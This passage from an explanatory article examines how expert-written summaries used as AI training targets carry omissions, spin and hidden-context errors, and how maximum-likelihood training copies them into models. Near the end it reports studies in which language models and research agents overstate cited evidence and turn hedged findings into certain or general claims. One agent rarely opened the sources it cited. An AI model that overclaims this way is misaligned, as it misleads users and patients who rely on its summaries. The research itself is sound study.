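# Expert-written summaries as training targets and the errors they pass on to models

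## What are expert-written summaries, and how do models learn from them?

An expert-written summary is a short text in which a trained person states what matters in something longer or harder to read, such as a scientific article, a court opinion, a patient's record or an X-ray image. The longer thing is the source. Doctors, lawyers, scientists and journalists write such summaries for readers who lack the time or the training to go through the source themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence have found another use for the same texts: they train models on them and score models by them. (A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from examples.)

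A summary that serves its reader well can still be a poor training example for a model. Its writer may leave out what the reader already knows, add information from outside the source text, and follow the habits of a profession. Researchers need to test the trained model to find out whether it repeats a given fault, because counting errors in abstracts or discharge notes only measures the quality of the summaries.

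### Who writes them, and for whom

Scientists write the abstracts of their own articles, mostly for colleagues deciding whether to read on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* that an abstract should give the study's purpose, procedures, main findings and their size, conclusions, and important limitations. The committee notes that many readers read only the abstract, and that abstracts often contain information that differs from the article.

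Journalists open a news story with a sentence that summarizes it for readers scanning the page. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues studied XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with such sentences.

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge note for the doctors who take over. One paragraph, the "Brief Hospital Course", recounts what the staff did, why they did it and what needs to happen next. For *What's in a Summary?* (2021), Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues collected these paragraphs from 109,726 admissions to a New York hospital. On average, each paragraph condenses about 19 notes, totalling some 11,800 words, into about 260 words.

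A radiologist's report describes an image for the doctor who ordered it, and its Impression section gives the key findings. In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released 227,835 chest X-ray studies from a Boston hospital with the reports that radiologists wrote in routine care. The radiologists could also see a note on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier images. For a model that gets only the new image, these are hidden context, meaning information that the expert had and the model lacks. The New York collection also has hidden context, because Adams and colleagues left out nursing notes, radiology reports, tables of test results and records of past visits.

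A headnote states one point of law from a court opinion, and an editor or court officer places it above the text. For American cases, editors at the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis write the headnotes, sometimes in the court's own words. The Robert Crown Law Library at Stanford recommends using headnotes to find cases but warns lawyers never to cite them, only the judge's text.

The shortest summaries are just a label or a short list of codes. For example, a pathologist grades a tumour for the doctor who has to choose a treatment, and a hospital coder reduces a two-week stay to a few diagnosis codes for insurers and statisticians.

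### Why developers use them

Researchers train models on expert-written summaries mostly because the summaries already exist. In *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*, Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a model on long texts and chose scientific papers partly because these "already come with ground truth summaries". They gathered 133,000 papers from the medical database PubMed and 215,000 from the preprint server arXiv, and used the existing abstracts as the summaries.

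New expert work costs much more. For *CUAD* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had law students mark 13,101 clauses in 510 contracts, with lawyers checking their work. They valued the result at over $2 million, based on at least four readings of each of 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour. They call this figure conservative, but it is closer to a middle estimate, since five minutes a page gives about $1.5 million and ten gives about $3.1 million. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal skills, 39 legal experts wrote questions and model answers, averaging three hours per item. In October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate and three hours per item, a collection the size of the PubMed one would cost about $160 million.

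Developers use existing summaries and rarely look at them closely. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues write that developers usually clean summaries scraped from the web by removing the page markup and applying a few simple rules to discard obviously bad ones. They do no further checks because there are too many summaries for anyone to read.

### Targets, labels and references

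Developers use expert-written summaries in three ways. The most direct is as targets in supervised training, where the model is given pairs of inputs and targets and learns to reproduce each target from its input.

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). Before each word it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. During training the developers feed it an article and look up the probability it gave to the first word of the real abstract, then to the second word given the first, and so on to the end. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole abstract *y* given the article *x*:

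p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to give the target summaries the highest possible probability. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily reward the model for sticking to the article, so the model can learn errors from the targets.

After training, a decoding method turns the model's word probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at every step, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives one word a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, greedy decoding always picks the first, and sampling picks it about six times in ten.

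Summaries can also be used to produce labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 224,316 chest X-ray images in which each study is labeled for 14 observations, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Radiologists read 700 studies afresh, 200 for development and 500 for the final test. For the rest, a program of hand-written rules searched the Impression for phrases that name one of the observations and classified each mention as affirmed, denied or hedged. It then labeled each observation positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank if the report did not mention it. In one sample report, a remark about old rib fractures gives "fracture: positive", a denial of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) gives a negative, and a pattern that might mean infection gives "pneumonia: uncertain".

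The image model then trains on the image and the labels, without the report. Observations that a report didn't mention were evidently counted as negative, because in the counts that Irvin and colleagues give for their training set, positive, uncertain and negative add up to 100 percent for every observation. A newer paper, *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, describes the same method with a large language model extracting the labels from reports instead of rules.

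An expert-written summary can also be a reference, the text against which developers score a model's output. The same collection of summaries often supplies both training targets and references. Cohan and colleagues, for example, trained on most of their abstracts and kept some back for scoring.

ROUGE is the best-known reference-based metric, meaning that it scores how closely an output matches a reference. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) found 2,834 papers that report it. One version, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Suppose the reference is "there is no fluid around the lungs" and a model writes "there is fluid around the lungs". All six of the model's words occur in the reference, so precision is 6/6. Six of the reference's seven words occur in the output, so recall is 6/7. The usual score, F1, combines the two as twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both texts,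 which gives 12/13, or 0.92. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The two sentences share four pairs, so the score is 8/11, or 0.73. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, and also gives 0.92.

The model has reported the opposite of the truth. If it had written "no pleural effusion", the correct technical term for the same finding, it would have shared one word with the reference and scored 0.20 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2, because ROUGE matches exact words and gives no credit for synonyms.

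ROUGE scores also depend on the settings used to compute them. Grusky found that reducing words to their stems before counting, so that "defects" matches "defect", raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points out of 100 on a standard news test. That is more than the average difference of 0.50 points among the five best models on that test.

### Ways for a summary to be wrong

A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source supports, whether or not that is true. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had picked to run for mayor of London. The journalist's introductory sentence correctly gives the year of the election as 2016, but it is unfaithful because the article doesn't give the year. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful even though it is false.

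If a clinician took a detail from the nursing notes, the full hospital record supports it, but the given source, which Adams and colleagues assembled, does not.

An unsupported statement is one that the given source does not back. Researchers often call this a "hallucination", even when a human wrote it. Some unsupported statements contradict the source, as a sentence saying that Goldsmith had lost the selection would. Others, such as "2016", add information that the article does not contain. Anyone with the article can catch a contradiction, but checking an addition takes outside knowledge, and the addition may well help the reader.

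Maynez and colleagues make a related distinction, based on where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material in the source, as when one model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", though the article presents him as Goldsmith's likely rival. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but they report that researchers have not agreed on this.

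An omission is information that the source contained and a reader of the summary needed, but the summary left out. The definition includes the reader's need because every summary leaves out nearly everything. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) specifies what readers of discharge summaries need in a checklist of dozens of questions. One question is whether the summary gives the reason for withholding or stopping a recommended treatment, which applies only if someone withheld or stopped one.

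Without a list of what a summary should cover, people disagree badly about what matters. Kryściński and colleagues asked annotators to summarise 100 news articles, averaging between 16 and 17 sentences each, and mark the sentences they had relied on. At least three annotators agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, the figure rose to only 1.4. A collection of summaries with no stated reader therefore has no clear standard for what to leave out.

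Errors can also be random or systematic. A hospital coder who occasionally types a wrong digit makes random errors, which follow no pattern and tend to cancel out over many examples. A coder who files every doubtful chest infection as pneumonia makes a systematic error, which recurs in the same kind of case, so a model learns it better with more examples. Both are label noise, which means any difference between the recorded labels and the true ones.

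### One headnote, used three ways

In an invented case, a court holds that a landlord is liable for a defect he knew of, unless the tenant hid it when the landlord came to repair it. The headnote reads, "Landlords are liable for defects." An editor could defend this because a lawyer searching for cases about defective flats will find the opinion and may then read it.

Taken alone, though, the headnote states a wider rule than the court did because it omits two conditions. It covers defects the landlord never knew about, which the court did not rule on, and it contradicts the opinion in cases where the tenant hid the defect.

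In training, the model receives the full opinion as input and the headnote as the target. The opinion contains both conditions, but training raises the probability of a sentence that omits them. A single pair barely changes a large model. If most headnotes in the collection omit such conditions, which would have to be checked in real headnotes, the model can learn a general habit of stating a rule without its conditions, and may do the same when summarizing opinions about employers or insurers. Greedy decoding would then omit the conditions almost every time, while sampling would occasionally include them.

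To create labels, a program scans the headnotes and marks every case under this headnote as "landlord liable". Developers pair the labels with the facts of each dispute and train a model to predict who is liable. Suppose that in one of these cases the court stated the rule but found that the tenant had hidden the defect, and so ruled that the landlord was not liable. If the editor wrote the same headnote, the case gets the same label. From enough such cases, the model learns that hiding a defect makes no difference. It can't learn the exception because its training data doesn't include the courts' opinions.

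Suppose developers use the headnote as a reference to compare two models that someone else has trained. One writes "landlords are liable for defects" and scores a perfect 1.00 on ROUGE-1. The other writes "landlords are liable for defects they knew of unless the tenant hid them". This includes all five of the reference's words but is 13 words long, so its precision is 5/13 and its F1 score is 0.56. The scoring doesn't change either model, but it misleads the developers, who will probably keep the worse one. Kryściński and colleagues note that some developers also use reinforcement learning to train a model directly on a score. If that score is ROUGE against this headnote, the model learns to leave out the conditions.

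## What do experts leave out, add or distort when they summarise?

The faults of expert-written summaries are easiest to see in medical abstracts, which researchers have been checking against their articles for decades. Abstracts are also the target summaries in the PubMed collection that Cohan and colleagues built. The people who write an abstract know the study better than anyone, so its faults rarely come from misunderstanding.

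One breast cancer trial illustrates most of these errors. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its abstract with the drug names masked. Four hundred women whose cancer had progressed despite hormone treatment received either treatment A or comparator B. The main outcome was the time until the disease progressed again, and its median was 5.4 months with A and 3.4 with B. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, so A looked slightly better. But its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with anything from a 26 percent lower rate with A to a 14 percent higher one. The trial's investigators nevertheless concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with the results slightly in its favour.

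### Omissions

Nearly all cancer abstracts leave out the same background that specialists already know, such as what tamoxifen is and how doctors judge that a tumour has progressed. These omissions don't harm specialists, but a model trained only on such abstracts sees no examples of anyone explaining that background.

The original abstract also left out results that might have reduced a specialist's interest. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used a rewritten version in an experiment on clinicians. This version adds the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the deaths, which were 35.4 percent with A and 33.5 percent with B.

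Some abstracts leave out even the basic result. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) collects counts from medicine. Of 303 abstracts of cost-effectiveness studies, 29 percent did not state what the researchers had compared the treatment with. Of 146 abstracts of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) on gum disease, 33 percent did not give the direction of the evidence.

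Summaries also leave out doubts. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI read 14,149 articles from eight journals and score from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims scored lowest in the discussion, where authors usually set out their reservations. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections scored about the same. No human checked the scores, because Thelwall wanted to know how a model reads these texts. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model takes from an abstract than of how scientists write. If authors short of space do tend to cut reservations and keep findings, the error is systematic.

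### Hidden context

Researchers have every table and figure in front of them when they write a trial's abstract, but the model may not. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) points out that neither the PubMed collection nor the paper's own new collection of 1.88 million medical and biological articles contains tables or figures. If an abstract quotes a survival rate that appears only in a table, the rate is correct, but nothing in the training pair's source text supports it. This error is also systematic, because the same kind of gap recurs across pairs even though the numbers differ. In radiology, a similar problem arises when earlier scans are missing from the training pair.

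Hidden context also makes it hard to count bad abstracts automatically. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues scored 10,000 abstracts with four measures of quality, most of them designed to check whether the article supports the abstract. One, FineSurE, uses a language model to look for errors sentence by sentence. Its average score was 0.85 out of 1, and the worst tenth of abstracts scored below 0.67. But an abstract can lose marks either because its author invented something or because it cites a number from a table that was deleted from the article, and the score doesn't show which. FineSurE also gave no usable result for over 4,000 of the abstracts, and the four measures often rated the same abstracts differently, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.52. The scores are good evidence that abstracts vary in quality, but they don't show how many are faulty.

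### Interpretation presented as a result

In the breast cancer abstract, the words "at least as effective" misinterpret the result, because failing to find a difference among 400 patients does not show that there is none. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) lists this as a form of spin, which means wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes other forms. Authors may drop the outcome that failed and report one that succeeded, claim that a treatment caused an effect when the design cannot show it, or extend the result to patients unlike those in the trial.

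Spin is common in abstracts of trials that did not confirm their main hypothesis. Boutron and colleagues found it in about 60 percent of a sample in 2010, according to Yun and colleagues. Audits of single fields have found rates from 44 to 71 percent. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* gives the lower figure, for emergency medicine, and Ajdovec and colleagues report the higher one as the top of a range. None of these figures covers successful trials, whose authors have less to gain from spin.

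In 2014 Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin influences experts. They chose published cancer trials whose main result was not significant and whose abstracts ended with a spun conclusion, then wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all of them trial authors, trial investigators or grant reviewers, to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read a spun abstract rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average than those who read one without spin (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they may have sensed that something was wrong and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

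Spin had a small effect on clinicians, and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. It swayed patients and caregivers more. In Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, spin in news stories raised their ratings by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Spin always favours the treatment, so the error is systematic.

### Stock phrases

Both versions of the breast cancer abstract contain the sentence "Both treatments were well tolerated," a stock phrase in drug trials that gives no figures on side effects. Such phrases produce systematic error when authors use them out of habit, whether or not the data fit.

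Language models may be changing how abstracts are phrased. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Formulaic phrases became four to ten times as frequent, and hedging words fell by 22.8 percent, while assertive language stayed level. This is consistent with models removing caution when they help authors write, though a comparison over time cannot prove that they do. If they do, training on recent abstracts partly means training on the writing style of earlier models.

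### Slips

Some abstracts are wrong. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, checked 44 articles from each of six leading medical journals. An examiner compared every piece of data in each abstract with the article's text, tables and figures. An abstract failed if any item was missing from the article or differed from it by more than rounding.

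Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39 percent) contradicted their article or included something that it did not. The rate ranged from 18 percent at the best journal to 68 percent at the worst. Contradictions appeared in 75 abstracts and additions in 54, with 25 abstracts containing both. A second examiner rechecked 42 of the articles and reached the same verdict on 38, which gives a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect). Many of the errors were trivial, such as "42 consecutive patients" where the article had 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Others were more serious, such as a 15-year survival rate given as 48 percent in the abstract and 58 percent in the article.

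Summaries of research on spin contain errors too. In the Oxford repository's copy of the abstract by Boutron and colleagues, the difference in rated rigour is −0.59, with a confidence interval from −1.13 to 0.05 and a P value of .034. An interval that includes zero does not fit that P value, so the upper end should evidently be −0.05, which would put −0.59 exactly in the middle. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news summary for cancer specialists, described abstracts "rewritten to contain spin", when the researchers had rewritten them to remove it.

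A lost minus sign is close to random error, because a model couldn't predict it from the article. Other numerical errors can be systematic. *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts*, a study in the *BMJ*, looked at P values near 0.05, the usual cut-off for calling a result significant. Twenty-nine trials had a value just below the cut-off and only five had one just above. The author could check the calculations for 27 of these trials. Four of the 23 results reported as significant were not, and one of the four reported as non-significant was. Correcting those five would still leave 20 significant results against seven. Miscalculation therefore explains only part of the imbalance, and the rest probably comes from authors' choices about what to analyse and report.

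### Honest disagreement

Competent people also choose different content from the same text. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared people who picked representative sentences from articles with programs that picked them by counting frequent words. The people agreed with one another more than chance would predict, but far less than the programs, which chose nearly the same sentences. In the companion paper, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) found that people were not even consistent with themselves, and suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. Almost sixty years later, the annotators whom Kryściński and colleagues recruited agreed with one another just as poorly.

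People who write freely differ even more. From 2001, the US standards agency NIST ran a series of summarisation contests called DUC, for which retired information analysts wrote the reference summaries. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over compared pairs of 50-word summaries that two people had written of the same 20 sets of news articles. On average, only 15 percent of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both summaries. For a set about military aircraft, one person wrote that crashes are more common than people suspect and that investigations always follow, while the other listed crashes by year and type of plane. The pair that overlapped most was about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but one summary put the spill at 8.4 million gallons and the other at 11.3 million. The figures cannot both be right, though each may match a different article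 in the set.

In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau built this disagreement into a scoring system, the pyramid method. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators break their summaries into content units, each a single piece of information regardless of wording. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Usually a few units appear in nearly every summary and many in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with that number of units. Suppose four people have summarised an article and the units have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. A two-unit summary can total at most 7, so one that contains the 4 and a 1 scores 5/7, or 0.71. One that contains the 3 and the 2 gets the same score, although the two summaries share no units.

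Disagreement acts like random error when many people write the summaries and their preferences differ. Harman and Over found that replacing one person's reference with another's changed the scores on a set of articles by 48 percent on average. But when the scores were averaged over all 20 sets, the 12 competing systems' scores under the original and replacement references had a correlation of 0.64, and most systems that did better under one group of references also did better under the other. Averaging does not remove a preference that all the writers share, or the taste of a single person who wrote the whole collection. Disagreement over diagnostic labels is different because one label may be true and the others false.

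### The defence from purpose

Much of what a critic would call omission is good summarising. *Computation in Linguistics*, an early collection on language processing by computer, defines an abstract as a selection of sentences that lets a reader decide whether to read the whole text. By that standard, the breast cancer abstracts did not need to list every secondary outcome, and a headnote is adequate if it leads a lawyer to the right opinion.

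This defence applies to omissions, but not to a wrong survival rate, and only weakly to spin. Clinicians in the 2014 experiment were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article when the abstract was spun, so spin affected the decision that abstracts exist to support. Clinicians are also 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article, according to a finding that Yun and colleagues cite, so many never see what the authors left out. When developers train a model on abstracts and then offer it to patients, its readers are no longer the people for whom the authors chose what to include.

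### What models copy and what they add

A language model may overclaim because the abstract it is given does, or because training has made it prone to overclaim regardless of what it reads. Most experiments so far address the first cause.

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 experiment and asked them the same questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. It raised ratings even from models that were good at detecting spin when asked to look for it. The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries the models wrote. Three models acting as judges, with no human raters, rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher from summaries of abstracts with spin than from summaries of the versions without it.

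Some of the 3.38-point effect may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts often contain unfavourable results that the spun ones lack. But the clinicians read the same texts and their ratings changed much less, perhaps because they knew from experience how researchers write up failed trials. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment cut the effect to 1.14 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

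Models also draw broader conclusions than the original does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They called a conclusion generalised if it was about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54 percent already contained a generalised conclusion, so simply counting broad claims in the summaries would overstate how many the models had added. Among the medical abstracts, the share was 20 percent. LLaMA 3.3 70B generalised in 89 percent of its summaries of the medical abstracts, and Claude 2 in 19 percent.

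The definition is strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as a fault, though many readers would accept it. Other changes matter more. In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

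Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who summarise medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the original articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Expert-written summaries are therefore probably not the only cause, since a model that imitated these experts, or the medical abstracts, would have generalised less. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to overgeneralise from science writing in their training data, or from human raters who reward confident answers, but they tested neither idea. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another untested explanation, that developers train models to trust scientific sources in order to limit misinformation.

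Models show the same tendency when the caution is stated in the input. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. One turned a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray into a definite one. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding made distortion worse, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of 0, which is close to greedy decoding. These results may both hold, because Belem and colleagues measured how certain the claims were, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad they were.

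Current research agents, which search the web and write long reports, still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems on four sets of questions. In every test, an automatic judge found at least 22 percent of the main claims materially stronger than the cited documents allowed. (A human annotator agreed with the judge on 62 percent of the claims it flagged, so the true rates may be lower.) Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2 percent of the documents it cited. When it was given their full text and told to match its claims to the evidence, its share of overstated claims fell from 61 percent to 25 percent. Its training stayed the same, so much of the problem lay in what it had read and how it was instructed.

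Paraskevopoulou and colleagues tested how the choice of abstracts affects a model by training copies of one small model on 1,000 abstracts each, drawn from a pool of 100,000. One copy got a random selection, and another got the abstracts that an automatic measure rated as best supported by their articles. On 500 new articles, the first copy scored 0.906 for faithfulness on FineSurE and the second scored 0.949. The gain is more convincing because FineSurE was not used to choose the abstracts, although the two selections may have differed in other ways, such as subject or style. This is fairly direct evidence that poorly supported targets make a model less faithful. It does not extend to spin, because nobody in these studies trained one model on spun abstracts and another on the same abstracts rewritten to remove the spin.

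## How does training copy an error from the target into the model?

Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever the experts wrote, including their errors. How often the model then repeats an error depends on which training cases contain it and on how developers turn the model's probabilities into text.

### What the objective rewards

Write x for a source, y for a target and θ for the model's adjustable numbers. Then p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, state the objective in its usual form. Training looks for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

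Σᵢ log p_θ(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ and y⁽ⁱ⁾ are the i-th source and its target, and Σᵢ is the sum over all training pairs. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which has its maximum at the same θ.

Now let q(y | x) be the share of experts who would write y for the source x. With enough training pairs, maximising the sum comes to the same thing as minimising the average loss for each source:

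L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log p_θ(y | x)

This time the sum runs over every possible target. Adding and subtracting Σ_y q(y | x) log q(y | x) splits the loss in two:

L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log q(y | x) + Σ_y q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p_θ(y | x)]

The first part measures how much the experts' targets vary. It doesn't contain θ, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the experts'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p_θ(y | x) equals q(y | x) for every y. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the experts' distribution exactly, including each error at its original rate.

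A more faithful model has a higher training loss. If 30 percent of targets contain a certain unsupported statement, a model that includes it with probability 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while one that includes it with probability 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93. Further training will push the second model's probability back towards 0.30.

Most collections have only one summary per article, so a model cannot learn q for a single article. Instead, it learns the share across articles that it treats alike.

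### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

Suppose 30 percent of the targets contain an unsupported statement, nothing in the source predicts which ones, and the model has learned this share exactly. Sampling then reproduces the statement about 30 percent of the time. Choosing the most probable output never reproduces it, because leaving it out always has a probability of 70 percent. If 70 percent of the targets contain the statement, sampling reproduces it about 70 percent of the time, and choosing the most probable output always does.

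The errors could also cluster while the average stays at 30 percent. Suppose 90 percent of the targets contain the statement in one third of the cases, and none do in the rest. That third might be articles about public funding, where journalists nearly always add a sum from a press release. The most probable output would then be wrong for every article in that third.

| Targets with the unsupported statement | Sampled outputs that contain it | Most probable outputs that contain it |
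|---|---|---|
| 30% of all cases, no pattern | 30% | 0% |
| 70% of all cases, no pattern | 70% | 100% |
| 90% of one third of cases, none elsewhere | 30% | 33% |

The pattern of an error matters more than its average rate. Pitkin and colleagues found faults in 39 percent of the medical abstracts they checked, but developers can't tell from that average whether a model trained on such abstracts would repeat the faults rarely or constantly.

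Clustering has this effect only if the model can recognise the cluster. If the extra sum appears whenever a particular journalist is on duty, but nothing in the article reveals who wrote it, the first row of the table applies.

These figures are for a single yes-or-no choice about the statement, but a real model writes word by word, and an unsupported detail can take many forms. Cao and colleagues give an example from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The article describes a new cancer research centre in Manchester and mentions funding but not the amount, which the journalist's summary gives as £12.8 million. Cao and colleagues generated summaries of the article with BART, a model trained on such pairs. They used beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings at each step, while greedy decoding keeps one. All six resulting summaries included an amount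 awarded to the university, ranging from £1.2 million to £5 million.

A model can state a sum even when its most probable complete sentence doesn't contain one. Suppose that for articles of this kind, 70 percent of targets state a sum, spread evenly over ten different sums, while the other 30 percent all use the same sentence without one. Each complete sentence with a sum then has a probability of 7 percent, so the sentence without a sum is the most probable. But greedy decoding chooses the most probable next word at each step. Where the two kinds of sentence diverge, it chooses the wording that leads to a pound sign, which has a probability of 70 percent, and then has to write some number. Cao and colleagues similarly blame the wording around the missing fact, since a phrase like "has been awarded" has a high probability even when no figure can follow it.

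### Random errors in labels

Labels are simpler than sentences because the model chooses from a fixed list. Suppose there are k possible labels and an annotator records the wrong one with probability e, picking each of the k − 1 wrong labels equally often. In cases where the true label is A, the recorded label is A with probability 1 − e, and any particular wrong label with probability e/(k − 1). A model that has learned these shares still ranks A first as long as

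1 − e > e/(k − 1)

Multiplying both sides by k − 1 gives (k − 1) − (k − 1)e > e, and therefore k − 1 > ke. The true label stays the most probable while

e < (k − 1)/k

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches 50 percent with two labels, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. Suppose pathologists sorting tumours into five grades got 70 percent of them wrong in this way. The true grade would still receive 30 percent of the labels, and each of the others 17.5 percent. A well-trained model that always chose the most probable grade would therefore be right every time.

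The result holds near the limit only with a lot of data. At an error rate of 79 percent, the true grade leads by only 1.25 percentage points instead of 12.5, so distinguishing that lead from chance takes roughly a hundred times as many examples.

It also needs errors that really are random, and expert errors seldom are. A pathologist who misjudges a tumour is likely to choose the neighbouring grade. If every mistake about grade 3 lands on grade 4, the limit for grade 3 drops from 80 percent to 50 percent however many grades there are. The general condition is that the true label must be more common than the most common wrong one, and it must hold in every kind of case that the model can tell apart. (Developers who know how often each label turns into each other one can correct for it during training.)

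### When the expert knew more than the model

So far the targets have been wrong or unsupported for no stated reason. Often the reason is hidden context, such as the earlier scan that a radiologist had on screen. Call the hidden context z. A model that never sees z can at best learn

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of hidden context z given the source x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that an expert who knew z would write y. The sum runs over all possible values of z. The formula describes the best case, in which the model has already learned everything it can from the training pairs, so adding more pairs of the same kind will not help.

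*behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) applies this to behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate experts. Sampling from the formula is equivalent to drawing a value of z at random from p(z | x) and then writing as if one had observed it. The expert wrote confidently because they knew z, but the model writes just as confidently after guessing it.

Suppose a set of articles about new research centres doesn't name the funder, which is the government in 60 percent of cases and a charity in 40 percent. The journalists always know the funder and name it in their summaries. A model trained perfectly on these summaries gives "government" a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore names the government every time and is wrong in 40 percent of cases. Sampling is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so it is wrong in 48 percent. Neither method produces a summary that leaves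 the funder unspecified, because no journalist wrote one.

Every target in this example is true, so fact-checking the summaries would not stop the model from learning to make false statements. Developers could give the model the journalist's other material, but Gao doubts that they can ever supply all of it. When they forget something, they can't tell from the output.

Gao also describes the opposite mismatch, in which the model knows more than the expert. A model that is good at mental arithmetic, trained on people who are not, will use a calculator as often as they did. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can hide how capable a model is. The essay makes its argument without an experiment. Its mathematics is sound for a model that fits its training data perfectly, but Gao notes that reinforcement learning can move a model away from the distribution of that data.

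### Omissions as a learned rule

The model can learn to copy an omission without guessing z, because the missing material is in the source. It learns what to leave out from how often experts mentioned each kind of content in each kind of source.

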